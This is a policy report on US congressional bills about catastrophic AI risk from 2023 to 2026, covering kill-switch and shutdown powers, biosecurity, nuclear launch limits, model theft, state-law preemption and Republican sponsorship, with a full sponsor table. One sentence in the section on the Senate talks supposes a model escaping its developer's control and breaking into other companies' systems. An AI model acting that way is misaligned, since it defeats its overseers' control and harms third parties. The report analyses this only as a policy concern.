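
Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, though neither could veto it. The order could require any of the four actions that a company must be able to take. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and report to Congress on the incident.

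A company would have 48 hours after receiving an order to ask the secretary to reconsider. The request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The order would stay in force throughout, so a company that used the full 48 hours could be offline for seven days before its request was decided.

The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order. Unlike a FRONTIER Act order, a shutdown under Lieu's bill could therefore continue long after the original danger had passed, unless the secretary lifted the order or the court overturned it.

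Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more than that from the model would lose more revenue by shutting down than it would pay in fines for refusing. A court injunction would probably be a stronger means of enforcement, and the attorney general could seek one if the secretary referred the case. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill has no prison term.

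### Moran, Luna and the Democrats who followed

Moran presented the bill as a matter of stewardship, saying in the launch statement that AI should keep advancing and that people must "keep the capability to control the technology we build", and calling for "achievable policy". Outside supporters, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, made most of the national security argument. The bill is therefore not security-framed by this report's test, even though it would amend the Homeland Security Act.

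Moran was interested in the subject before the Hugging Face breach. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, he had introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in late June that would require developers to report safety incidents. The count includes that bill too.

Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, became the second Republican cosponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act on September 15, according to *AI Kill Switch Act* from the bill tracker PRIA. Democrat Suhas Subramanyam joined the same day, which kept the list even at two Republicans and two Democrats, counting Lieu. Nine more Democrats joined in October, and as of October 19 the bill had 13 sponsors and cosponsors, two of them Republican.

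In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the bill's sponsor, wanted it passed in the lame-duck session and told Bloomberg Government that this was possible. Broadband Breakfast reported that House Democrats had elected him caucus chair on November 18, so he would help lead the new majority from January.

Stanciuc's article on the Senate's AI proposals reported that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would introduce a kill switch bill. The count does not include that announcement.

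### Biological weapons

Three years earlier, Republicans had backed bills limited to gathering information. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced the AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 4704) on July 18, 2023. Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey and Republican Ted Budd introduced a Senate version, S. 2399, the next day.

The bill would have required the health department's office for preparedness and response to assess whether people could use AI to develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons. The office would have included a summary in the National Health Security Strategy, the government's plan for health emergencies. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the bill as applying mainly to the government rather than to companies. The bill would not have required AI developers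 to test anything or answer the office's questions.

LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) lists two Republicans on the House bill, Dan Crenshaw of Texas and Marcus Molinaro of New York. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) gives totals of three Republican and two Democratic cosponsors but no names, so another Republican probably joined later. It shows one Republican cosponsor and no Democratic ones on the Senate bill. The House bill went to a health subcommittee within days, and both versions lapsed with the 118th Congress.

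Budd and Markey paired their bill with the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) lists the second bill as S. 2346. It would have required the health secretary to prepare a strategy for responding to the misuse of AI, particularly to make biological or chemical weapons. The launch statement from Budd's office, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, contains the phrase "potential catastrophic threats". The count includes both bills as measures against catastrophic risk.

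There is less evidence for the 119th Congress. NC Political News' *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* reproduces an undated announcement of the strategy bill alone. The senators announced the two bills together in 2023, so this may be a reintroduction, but without a date or bill number it does not add to the count. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) gives examples of related bills in the 119th Congress, including Todd Young's Future of AI Innovation Act and a bill to prepare biological data for use in AI models, but mentions neither of Budd's bills.

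Some Republicans have gone beyond proposing studies and sought to regulate the manufacture of DNA, a later step in making a biological weapon. An AI model can propose a dangerous DNA sequence, but someone still has to obtain the physical DNA, usually by ordering it from a company. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act with Amy Klobuchar to require companies that make or sell synthetic DNA to screen orders, according to Rocco's *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*, Lucas named Georgia Republican Rich McCormick as a partner of Colorado Democrat Yadira Caraveo on an earlier screening bill. The House Science Committee approved that bill by voice vote in September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science,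 Space and Technology Committee*.

The count excludes both bills because they regulate DNA rather than AI models. They would still reduce, but not eliminate, the danger from a model whose safeguards had failed. AI can design harmful sequences that current screening tools might miss, according to federal standards experts cited by the Congressional Research Service.

The White House adopted part of this approach on November 5, 2026. Its new policy requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, but privately funded buyers could still use uncertified ones. Cotton's bill would close much of that gap by putting the duty on every seller.

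### Nuclear launch

In April 2023, Lieu introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act (H.R. 2894) in the House with Don Beyer, a fellow Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. Markey introduced the Senate version.

The bill would have prohibited federal spending on any autonomous weapons system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or choose targets for one, without meaningful human control. It would still have allowed software to help officers detect incoming missiles, for example, as long as people made the decision to fire. Buck supported military uses of AI in general but called it reckless to use AI for a launch without a human chain of command.

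The ban is a borderline case for the count, since it would have applied to a simple automatic trigger as much as to an advanced model and placed no duty on AI companies. The count includes it because it would have prevented a catastrophe that a more capable model might make more likely, as commanders might be more tempted to trust the model's judgment. Buck's signature shows concern about one military use of AI, but is little evidence of whether he would have supported rules for private laboratories. He resigned from Congress in March 2024, before most of the bills in this record existed.

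### Protecting laboratories from theft

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919), introduced in June 2025, addresses the risk that a foreign government could steal an AI model. Republicans Darin LaHood of Illinois and John Moolenaar of Michigan backed it at introduction, along with Democrats Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois. LaHood and Gottheimer sat on the House Intelligence Committee, and Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi led the House's select committee on China.

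The bill would have the National Security Agency's AI Security Center write a "playbook" for protecting advanced AI systems. The playbook would identify weak points in laboratories and data centers, and the components, such as model weights, that would help a rival most if stolen. Companies would not have to follow it, whereas Romney's bill would have made its security standards compulsory.

The count includes this bill because model theft is also a safety problem. A thief could remove a model's safeguards, and its developer could no longer shut it down. The bill is framed as a security measure, and its Republican supporters came to AI through intelligence and competition with China rather than concern about models escaping control.

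### What became law through the defense bill

Standalone AI bills rarely become law. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, showed one enacted measure as of June 16, 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The NDAA has been a better route for measures on catastrophic risk, and a Republican had used it successfully just before the period covered here.

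Rob Portman, a Republican senator from Ohio, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022 with Michigan Democrat Gary Peters. It became law that December as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023. The act required the homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of the worst risks to humanity over the next 30 years, and to update it at least every 10 years. They also had to plan how to keep civilians safe and supplied after a catastrophe and to test the plan in an exercise.

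AI was a small part of the act. The dangers it listed included pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe climate change, and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies such as AI. The assessment, which the research institute RAND published for the department in 2024, treated AI as one of six hazards. The act put no duty on AI developers and gave nobody the power to stop a model. It serves as a baseline from the 117th Congress, before ChatGPT had made AI a major political subject, and shows that a Republican could then get a law on extreme risks passed when it required only studies and plans.

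The nuclear proposal became law in a weaker form. The NDAA for fiscal year 2025, enacted in December 2024, made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Lieu and Buck's bill would have cut off funding for a system that violated that requirement. The enacted version has no such penalty, so Congress would have to notice a violation and respond to it.

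The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 appears to give the National Security Agency a similar instruction on protecting AI from theft. If so, companies can still decide what to do with the agency's advice. No comparable law lets the government shut down a model. As of November 16, 2026, Congress had enacted no broad authority to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Studies compared with a shutdown power

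| Bill | What the government would do | Republicans who signed | Date of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 4704) | Study the risk | Crenshaw, Molinaro and probably one more | 118th Congress |
| Senate version (S. 2399) | Study the risk | Budd | 118th Congress |
| AI public health strategy bill (S. 2346) | Write a strategy | Budd | Introduction, July 2023 |
| Nuclear launch bill (H.R. 2894) | Refuse to fund certain weapons | Buck | Introduction, April 2023 |
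| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919) | Write security advice | LaHood, Moolenaar | Introduction, June 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Order a shutdown | Moran, Luna | October 19, 2026 |

Two Republicans signed on to the AI Kill Switch Act, and between one and three signed on to each of the other bills in the table, so the counts don't show a strong Republican preference for studies over shutdown powers. Republicans also had less than three months to sign on to the AI Kill Switch Act, compared with almost a year and a half for H.R. 4704. With numbers this small, one more signature on either bill would change the ranking.

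The two bills differ more clearly in their Democratic support. Republicans made up about half of the sponsors and cosponsors of H.R. 4704, but only two of the 13 on the AI Kill Switch Act. The shutdown power did not drive away the Republicans who had signed, but only Democrats joined after September. The approaching midterm election may have been one reason, since Republicans had less to gain from joining a Democratic leader's bill in October.

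The two kinds of bill also attracted different Republicans. Buck and Molinaro had left Congress by 2026, and Budd, as a senator, could not cosponsor a House bill. Crenshaw, LaHood and Moolenaar could have joined Moran and Luna but had not done so by October 19. They may have signed the earlier bills out of an interest in biological weapons or foreign spying that did not extend to stopping an American company's model.

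## Overriding state AI laws as a condition of Republican support

Many Republicans will accept federal duties on AI developers only if the federal law also overrides state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Many Democrats and safety groups want the federal duties but refuse to give up state laws to get them, because states have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has not. In 2025, Republican leaders tried twice to get Congress to override state laws, offering almost nothing in return, and failed both times.

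### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In June 2025, Ted Cruz wrote the Senate's version of a moratorium on state AI laws for President Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority but restricts it to budget matters. Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal funds, which a state could lose if it enforced its AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cited an estimate by the consumer group Public Citizen that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, from deepfake bans to rules for autonomous vehicles.

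Some of the resistance came from Cruz's own state, Texas, which had an AI law due to take effect in 2026. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called his provision "federal overreach", according to The Texas Tribune (2025). In the US Senate, Marsha Blackburn became the leading Republican opponent, and Josh Hawley also spoke against the moratorium. Blackburn negotiated a weaker, five-year version with Cruz. Critics said it would still hurt consumers, and Maria Cantwell said it did "nothing to protect kids or consumers", as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote against it.

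The tally makes Republican opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal research group that opposed the moratorium, attributed the defeat more to how drafters had fitted the measure to the reconciliation rules than to senators' dislike of a ban. Blackburn said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections, such as rules on children's safety online, so a senator with her view might accept preemption as part of a larger bill.

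### The defense bill and the executive order

Cruz promised in September 2025 to revive the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Biometric Update, a technology news site. That month he also introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let the government suspend federal rules that AI companies said were holding them back. At that point he was proposing to reduce both state and federal regulation.

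The Center for American Progress wrote that House Republican leaders were considering using the NDAA to pass preemption by November 17, and that Trump endorsed the idea the next day. The attempt failed in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited the defeat to a coalition that included the Trump ally Steve Bannon, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, child-safety groups and AI safety advocates. It argued that Cruz and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had lost both times because they offered no meaningful federal standard. That explanation fits the two defeats, but a strong standard for frontier models might not have satisfied the child-safety groups, which had other concerns.

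Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, with Cruz and Howard Lutnick beside him. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but this one directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. Fortune (2026) reported that six months later, states were regulating AI more than before.

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and preemption of state laws that imposed "undue burdens", while leaving states some authority. A Senate Republican framework from about the same time came closer to a trade, combining preemption with an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update. Hawley's bill uses the same name for its testing program, so the idea of mandatory testing had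 entered a package built around overriding state laws.

### What the Great American AI Act draft would have overridden

After supporting the 2025 moratorium, Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis by Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan agreed to work with him after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Their June 2026 draft gave Democrats safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, and gave Republicans a ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model.

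*The Great American AI Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, would have ended its ban on state regulation of AI development after three years unless Congress renewed it. The section on audits would have expired the same day, so neither party could have kept its provision after the other party's expired. The text defined "development" as everything a developer did before release, including choosing training goals, training the model and deciding whether it was safe enough to deploy. States could still have regulated what happened after release and enforced general laws, such as those on fraud.

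It was unclear which state laws the clause would override. IAPP read it fairly narrowly, as letting states continue to regulate how people use AI. In a Q&A, Lori Trahan's office (2026) said that it would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI-generated content. The office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

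Bullock thought that courts would read the clause more broadly. Suppose a state bars companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Although the law regulates a product already on the market, a court might decide that the state is in effect regulating development if a company can comply only by retraining its model. The Supreme Court reasoned this way about a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law prevented the state from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court found that the sales ban effectively regulated them.

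On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden parts of Texas's AI law, which forbids developing a system in order to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also have overridden Colorado's AI law. Bullock considered the federal half of the draft the best framework anyone had proposed, but judged the whole draft "net-negative as written" because of its preemption clause.

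Advocacy groups objected at once. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group was already running advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

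### The narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the clause before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and reporting of safety incidents (Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It creates federal duties in roughly the same areas.

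| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Any law specifically regulating model development | New obligations in the three listed areas |
| How long the override lasts | Three years | No end date |
| Laws protecting children from AI | No specific exception | Specifically preserved |
| California's law on training data summaries | Overridden | Probably preserved |
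| Rules on a state's own use of AI | No specific exception | Specifically preserved |

The FRONTIER Act's override of state laws is worded more narrowly than the draft's, but it would last longer. The draft would have let states write new rules after three years, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make them wait until Congress changed the law, however much AI had advanced.

A judge might take the word "new" to mean that states can keep enforcing their existing laws. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says that the clause is aimed at the existing California, New York and Illinois laws, so the sponsors evidently meant to override those.

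The override also covers more companies than the federal duties do. It protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the duties begin only above 10^26 training operations. A small company might train a specialized biology model with a hundredth of that computation and then find that intruders have stolen the weights. The bill would not require the company to tell the federal government, and no state could require it to report the theft under a law aimed at AI developers. This gap would matter if smaller models became dangerous.

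The clause still leaves states some surprising powers. A state law that only prohibited releasing a model able to help make a nerve agent might survive, because it would not concern disclosure, audits or incident reports. The June draft would probably have overridden it. But the state would have trouble enforcing such a law, because it could not require an outside audit of what the model could do. California's protection for whistleblowers at AI companies would probably also survive.

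The changes won over several critics. In *What They’re Saying*, published by Lori Trahan's office, Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws. Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, welcomed the revision. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional statements. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies audits of AI companies, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for risk frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers, but it doesn't delay the override until then.

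Republican support did not grow in the same way. The only Republicans on a September list from the U.S. House of Representatives were Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, who had all backed the June draft. All three stayed on after the override was narrowed. The lack of new Republican backers suggests that preemption alone doesn't bring in many Republicans, at least without their leaders' backing, which Bullock said neither main author appeared to have.

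### Trahan's November revision

Trahan released a revised version of the FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, after Democrats had won the next House majority in the midterm elections. Republicans Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin had all signed on to the July bill, but none had formally signed on to the revision by early December. Their formal support therefore applies only to the July text, which includes an override of state laws.

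They may have been absent from the revision because they opposed it, but they may also have wanted more time, and a new text so late in the Congress had little chance of passing anyway. Still, the partnership had produced two joint texts in seven weeks during the summer, and Trahan was now publishing without a Republican partner. She also had less reason to make concessions to get one, because from January Democrats would decide which bills reached the House floor, although a bill would still have to get past the Senate and the president.

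### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a similar bargain. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that their bill might be ready for introduction the following week. It was considerably tougher than Thune and Klobuchar's 2023 bill, which relied on companies to certify their own systems.

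In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) described its main terms, drawing on Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Such a duty is broader than a list of required tests, because a developer that ran every standard test but ignored a known weakness could still breach it.

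The government could also block the release of models it deemed unsafe, and developers could challenge its decisions in federal court. In return, states could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

This was a large concession for Republican leaders. A year earlier, Cruz had wanted to suspend state laws and loosen federal ones. He was now discussing a power to keep a product off the market, which the FRONTIER Act would allow only in an emergency. The proposed override was also narrower than the 2025 moratorium because it would have applied only to particular dangers.

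In public, the negotiators described different bills. Cruz wrote of catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts who would verify and test their models. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, and she included sophisticated cyberattacks among the dangers. A model that escaped its developer's control and broke into other companies' systems would fit Cantwell's description of the dangers much better than Cruz's.

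The talks had already been delayed once, when Cruz canceled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, according to Stan. By mid-September, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, also found the two sides divided over how far the bill should go. Both disputes were harder to resolve because the House was due to meet for only one week before the November 3 election, and the Senate for three.

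The state override probably made a deal more difficult too. Twenty organizations asked Senate leaders on September 16 to preserve states' right to go beyond federal rules, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Encode and Public Knowledge, which had both welcomed the FRONTIER Act, were among them. They would accept federal minimum standards, but Cruz and Thune were offering strong federal powers combined with limits on what states could do about the same risks. A Democrat who accepted that offer would have had to defend it to the groups campaigning hardest for federal regulation.

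By September 29, the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election, and Cruz told Everett and Gold he was "frustrated by that". He had not ruled out a markup in the lame-duck session, but none of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues reviewed in December came from the talks.

The negotiators introduced no bill, so this report's count of signatures does not reflect their talks, which are the clearest evidence that two of the most powerful Republicans in the Senate would consider letting the government block a model.

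### The case for a single national rule

Republican sponsors usually argue that differing state laws would burden companies. Jay Obernolte's office presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations". A developer sells the same model across the country, so one state's strict law can affect how it builds the model for everyone. Small companies may be burdened most. For example, California's law on training data summaries has no size threshold, so it applies to startups as well as Google.

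A commentary in Fortune (2026) replied that the supposed patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality", since state laws increasingly work as national standards. This is a good answer for frontier safety. Bullock found the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially identical, so a company can use much the same risk framework in all three states. The answer is weaker for AI law as a whole, because states also regulate uses such as hiring software and chatbots, but a bill about catastrophic risk doesn't need to override those laws.

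Bullock made a better argument for federal action, based on expertise. If AI becomes a serious security threat within a few years, the federal government will have to handle it. It can't assemble a capable regulator in a few months, so it should start now. State laws are limited. The Illinois law requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. AI companies choose and pay the auditors, who could end up competing to be the least demanding. Elon Musk's company xAI complied with California's transparency law by publishing what Bullock called a "barebones" framework. A federal agency with the power to set minimum standards could demand more.

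This is a strong case for federal duties, but it doesn't show that Congress must remove state ones. Federal inspectors could test a model for help with biological weapons while California continued to require public reports about it. The extra paperwork would be a modest expense for a developer spending billions of dollars. The need for preemption is mostly political, because Republicans such as Obernolte might not vote for the federal duties without it. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how good those duties are and how well the Commerce Department would enforce them. Bullock had doubts about enforcement because Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

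### The case for keeping state laws

Safety groups want to keep state laws mainly because state legislatures can pass them. California, New York and Illinois acted while Congress was still debating, and Carson described states as a backstop for when Congress stalls. Overriding state laws would also block future ones, which Bullock thought mattered more than losing existing laws. As models become more dangerous, states will probably be willing to pass measures in 2027 or 2028 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, those measures could not include stronger audits or faster incident reports, even if the federal rules were outdated.

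Supporters of the bargain can answer that state laws don't help much in an emergency. Bullock expected more episodes like the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 if Congress did nothing, with officials making up the rules case by case. State legislatures can't fix this because they can't tell federal agencies how to use their powers. One drawback of preserving state laws by rejecting a federal bill is that this problem would remain.

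Some Republicans want federal regulation that keeps state laws in place. Celeste Maloy backed the SAFE AI Act draft partly because it would leave Utah free to write its own safeguards. Her position also avoids preemption, the hardest part of a deal for Democrats to accept. But no other Republican had publicly joined her by early December, while the July bill with preemption had three Republican backers.

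## Which Republicans signed, by chamber and Congress

Between January 2023 and early December 2026, 28 bills that meet this report's test had at least one Republican sponsor or cosponsor who can be named. Only six had three or more, including the FRONTIER Act, which had three.

The table below lists all 28. A plus sign means the bill had at least that many signers, and a date in brackets is the date of that count. "One more" means that a tracker's party total includes a Republican it does not name. J. Moran is Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas, and N. Moran is Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas.

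| Bill | Congress | Introduced | Type of provision | Republican sponsor | Republican cosponsors | Total signers | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch bill (H.R. 2894) | 118th | Apr. 2023 | Limit on weapons funding | – | Buck | 3+ | Introduced |
| AI public health strategy bill (S. 2346) | 118th | July 2023 | Response strategy | – | Budd (possibly the sponsor) | 2 (July 2023) | Introduced |
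| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 4704) | 118th | July 18, 2023 | Risk study | – | Crenshaw, Molinaro, one more | 6 (118th) | Introduced |
| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (S. 2399) | 118th | July 19, 2023 | Risk study | – | Budd | 2 (118th) | Introduced |
| TEST AI Act | 118th | 2023 | Voluntary testing | – | Thune, Risch, Blackburn | 4+ | Unconfirmed |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | 118th | Nov. 15, 2023 | Disclosure and self-certification | Thune | Wicker, Capito, one more | 8 (May 2024) | Senate calendar |
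| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | 118th | Apr. 18, 2024 | Voluntary testing | – | Young, Blackburn, Wicker, Rounds | 9 (final) | Senate calendar |
| VET AI Act | 118th | 2024 | Voluntary guidelines | – | Capito | 2+ | Approved in committee |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) | 118th | Sept. 9, 2024 | Voluntary testing | Obernolte | Lucas, at least one more | 11+ | Approved in committee |
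| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9720) | 118th | Sept. 20, 2024 | Voluntary incident reporting | – | Obernolte | 2+ | Approved in committee |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | 118th | Dec. 19, 2024 | Review before release | Romney | J. Moran | 5 (Dec. 2024) | Introduced |
| TEST AI Act (S. 1633) | 119th | May 7, 2025 | Voluntary testing | – | Blackburn, Risch | 3+ | Introduced |
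| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | 119th | May 2025 | Whistleblower protection | Grassley | Hawley, Blackburn | 6 (May 2025) | Introduced |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460) | 119th | May 2025 | Whistleblower protection | Obernolte | – | 2+ | Introduced |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919) | 119th | June 2025 | Advice on preventing theft | LaHood | Moolenaar | 4 (June 2025) | Introduced |
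| VET AI Act (S. 2615) | 119th | July 2025 | Voluntary guidelines | – | Capito, Young | 3+ | Introduced |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | 119th | Sept. 29, 2025 | Mandatory testing | Hawley | Blackburn | 3 (June 2026) | Introduced |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (S. 3202) | 119th | Late 2025 | Advice on preventing theft | Young | – | 2+ | Introduced |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | 119th | Feb. 26, 2026 | Voluntary testing | Young | Blackburn | 4 (Sept. 2026) | Introduced |
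| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | 119th | Mar. 26, 2026 | Disclosure | – | Lawler | 3+ | Introduced |
| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | 119th | Apr. 2026 | Testing center, among much else | – | Obernolte | 5 (2026) | Introduced |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | 119th | June 18, 2026 | Voluntary flaw reporting | – | Hurd | 3 (June 2026) | Approved in committee |
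| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | 119th | June 18, 2026 | Voluntary testing | Obernolte | Babin, Mann, Franklin, at least one more | 7+ | Approved in committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | 119th | June 25, 2026 | Mandatory incident reporting | N. Moran | – | 1 (July 2026) | Introduced |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (H.R. 9914) | 119th | July 2026 | Risk sharing between companies | Latta | – | 2+ | Introduced |
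| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105) | 119th | July 23, 2026 | Risk sharing between companies | – | Banks | 2 (July 2026) | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | 119th | July 23, 2026 | Shutdown power | – | N. Moran, Luna | 13 (Oct. 19, 2026) | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 119th | July 23, 2026 | Disclosure, audits, emergency orders | Obernolte | Franklin, Houchin | 6 (Sept. 2026) | Introduced |

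Republicans sponsored at least 13 of the 28 bills. The AI Incident Reporting Act is the only one without a Democratic sponsor. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists only Nathaniel Moran as a sponsor. The 28 bills in the table include four pairs of companion bills, so there are 24 separate texts.

At least seven of the bills got through committee, but none is known to have passed a chamber. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9720 five days after its introduction, according to Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024). Supporters of the first Future of AI Innovation Act hoped to attach it to the 2024 defense bill, but a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz, resisted, Axios reported.

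### Drafts, outlines and uncertain cases

Several Republicans backed proposals that do not belong in the main table, either because nobody had introduced them or because they may not meet the test.

| Proposal | Date | Republicans | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework on extreme AI risks | Apr. 2024 | Romney, J. Moran | Became S. 5616 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | By June 2026 | Blackburn | Proposal for a national AI framework |
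| Great American AI Act | June 4, 2026 | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | Discussion draft; part of it became H.R. 9925 |
| Senate bill under negotiation | Sept. 2026 | Thune, Cruz | Talks stalled without a public text |
| Kill switch bill | 2026 | Kennedy | Announced |
| Transparency bill enforced by the Federal Trade Commission | Sept. 2026 | Britt, Lankford | Unclear whether it covers model safety |
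| SAFE AI Act | Nov.–Dec. 2026 | Maloy | Discussion draft |

The Future of Privacy Forum is the source for Blackburn's proposal. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the Great American AI Act draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, so excluding drafts omits some of the most prominent efforts. But counting them would add only five Republicans to those in the main table: Cruz, Kennedy, Britt, Lankford and Maloy.

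### What an outside tracker added

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, lists the lead sponsors of well over a hundred AI bills in the 119th Congress. It includes three bills that earlier sections did not cover, one of which is the Senate version of the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, from Todd Young and Arizona Democrat Mark Kelly.

The other two are companion bills. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the House bill with Democrat George Whitesides. Democrat Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the Senate version. The bills would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks, or when they agree to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model after giving written notice. Competitors who made such an agreement today might be sued for colluding. The bills count as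 measures against catastrophic risk because they would let several laboratories hold back a dangerous model together.

Steptoe also names Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican, on the flaw-reporting bill.

One debatable omission is the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, from Texas Republican August Pfluger, which passed the House on November 19, 2025. It would have the Department of Homeland Security report every year on terrorist threats involving generative AI. This count excludes the bill because it covers terrorists' use of AI in general, which could include propaganda as well as weapons. Including it would give the count one bill that passed a chamber and would add Florida Republican Rick Scott, who leads the Senate version.

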